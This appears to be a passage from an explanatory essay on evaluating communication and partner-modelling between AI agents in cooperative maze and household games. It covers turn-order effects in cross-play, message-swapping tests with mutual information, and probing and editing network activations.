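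In one failed run, two copies of Grok-3 described squares by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The mismatch was hidden at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. So even copies of the same model don't always share a convention, particularly when they could easily have used another.

Mixed pairs brought a further complication, because the score depended on who spoke first.

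| Who speaks first | Who replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

In Davidson and colleagues' published example, o3 began by explaining its coordinates, listing every square it could see and asking about particular hidden ones. GPT-4.1-mini began by suggesting a move to the right. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly imitated its partner's style and did not describe the whole map. o3 could give its partner the necessary information, but whether it did depended on how the conversation started.

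The researchers then let o3 write the opening message before replacing it with a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini. The two copies did much better than a pair that had started without o3. o3 had seen only half of the map, so it could not have revealed the route. According to Davidson and colleagues, its message established how to describe the maze, so the rest of the coordination only required following instructions.

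An agent can therefore create a protocol for its partner during the episode. A secret-quality check would miss this, because it covers only what the agents receive at the start. A tester who wants to know whether both agents can coordinate should let each go first in half of the runs. Even then, a scripted agent could do well by sending its entire map in a standard format and agreeing to any legal move, because nothing forces it to choose what to share.

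Agents also tend to disagree more when their partner is a different model. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model. This could make cross-play a better test of whether an agent can correct a misunderstanding. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly claimed that its map showed a wall, then corrected itself after Grok-3-mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier described the same square as open. Grok-3-mini had kept track of what its partner's map contained, but following the rule "object if your partner contradicts itself" would have had the same result.

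### Changing the message

A tester can learn something about the existing partners by interfering with their messages to each other. This approach goes back at least to *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does.

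The difference matters because agents can appear to communicate even when their messages don't affect their partners. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' choices. The agents could exchange messages before choosing. One learned to send messages that matched its next action, so an observer might have concluded that it was telling its partner what it planned to do.

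The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The senders' original messages matched their own actions just as closely as before, even though those messages could not have influenced the other agent. This match was a by-product of using the same network layers for messages and actions, and it almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

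To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues keep the situation fixed, change only the message and record what the receiver does. They calculate the mutual information between the message m and the receiver's action a, which is the amount that one reveals about the other:

I = Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Suppose A is equally likely to tell B that the top or the bottom shelf is free. If B always uses the shelf A names, each matching pair of message and action has probability ½, and I is 1 bit. If B ignores the message, I is 0. In the original experiment, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two actions per player, and in nearly all of the larger games.

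Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting a message can give misleading results. A neural network may fail because it has never encountered an empty message, even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is safer to substitute another plausible message. Zhu and colleagues did this in Minecraft, swapping one request for another, and the receiver carried out the wrong task every time.

For a benchmark with clean secrets, testing whether A's messages influence B adds evidence that the messages contributed to the result. If B puts the frame on cabinet 43 whatever A sends, the team's success is not evidence of communication. However, a B scripted to "use the shelf that A names" gets the maximum influence score of 1 bit, so the test can show that B acts on A's messages but can't rule out that B is following a script.

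To learn about A's model of its partner, the tester should change what B tells A. This is the camera-feed test with a message in place of the camera. B reports "I can't see the fridge from here" in one version and "I can see the fridge from here" in the other. A secret-quality check should catch a written clause specifying A's response to each report, but neither test would find a clause that A learned in training.

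### Looking inside the agent

A tester with access to an agent's network can also look for the partner model itself. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a network. Using probes, Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's network contained information about its opponent's next action. But the probes were almost as accurate without the opponent's message, because the agents could work out much the same thing from the rewards. This helps explain why the agents ignored the messages.

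A probe for partner knowledge would be used to predict whether B knows that the door is open, but it could succeed even on the scripted A. In the original house, B knows about the door only if A has told it, and A may well keep a record of whether it has used its message. A probe that reads this record will be right about B every time, although A has never considered what B knows. The tester needs episodes in which B's knowledge doesn't match that record, for example because B has seen the door through a window and A has noticed.

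Accurate probes show only that the network contains the information. To find out whether A uses it, the tester can edit the network while it runs, replacing the pattern for "B doesn't know" with the pattern for "B knows". If A chooses its messages based on what B knows, it should stop reporting the door and name a free shelf instead, whereas if it follows a script or a habit, it should keep reporting the door.

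This would be stronger evidence than a clean secret because it tests the process that produces the message. But the edit could accidentally change something else. If the same pattern also records that A has already sent its message, the scripted A will fall silent, and the tester might mistake this for a response to B's knowledge. A switch to naming the shelf is therefore more convincing than silence. The tester should also make random edits of the same size and check that A still knows where the door and the tray are.

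A script with the clause "if B knows about the door, name a shelf" would also pass the editing test. This is less of a problem than for the other tests, because the agent can follow the clause only if it has an estimate of what B knows.

Reading a network's internals can be difficult. Outsiders cannot examine those of closed models such as GPT-5.2, and measuring a model may change its behaviour. Hayler and colleagues had to turn off written reasoning to read action probabilities directly from open models in the cat-and-dog game. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played almost perfectly with reasoning on, then chose much worse actions.
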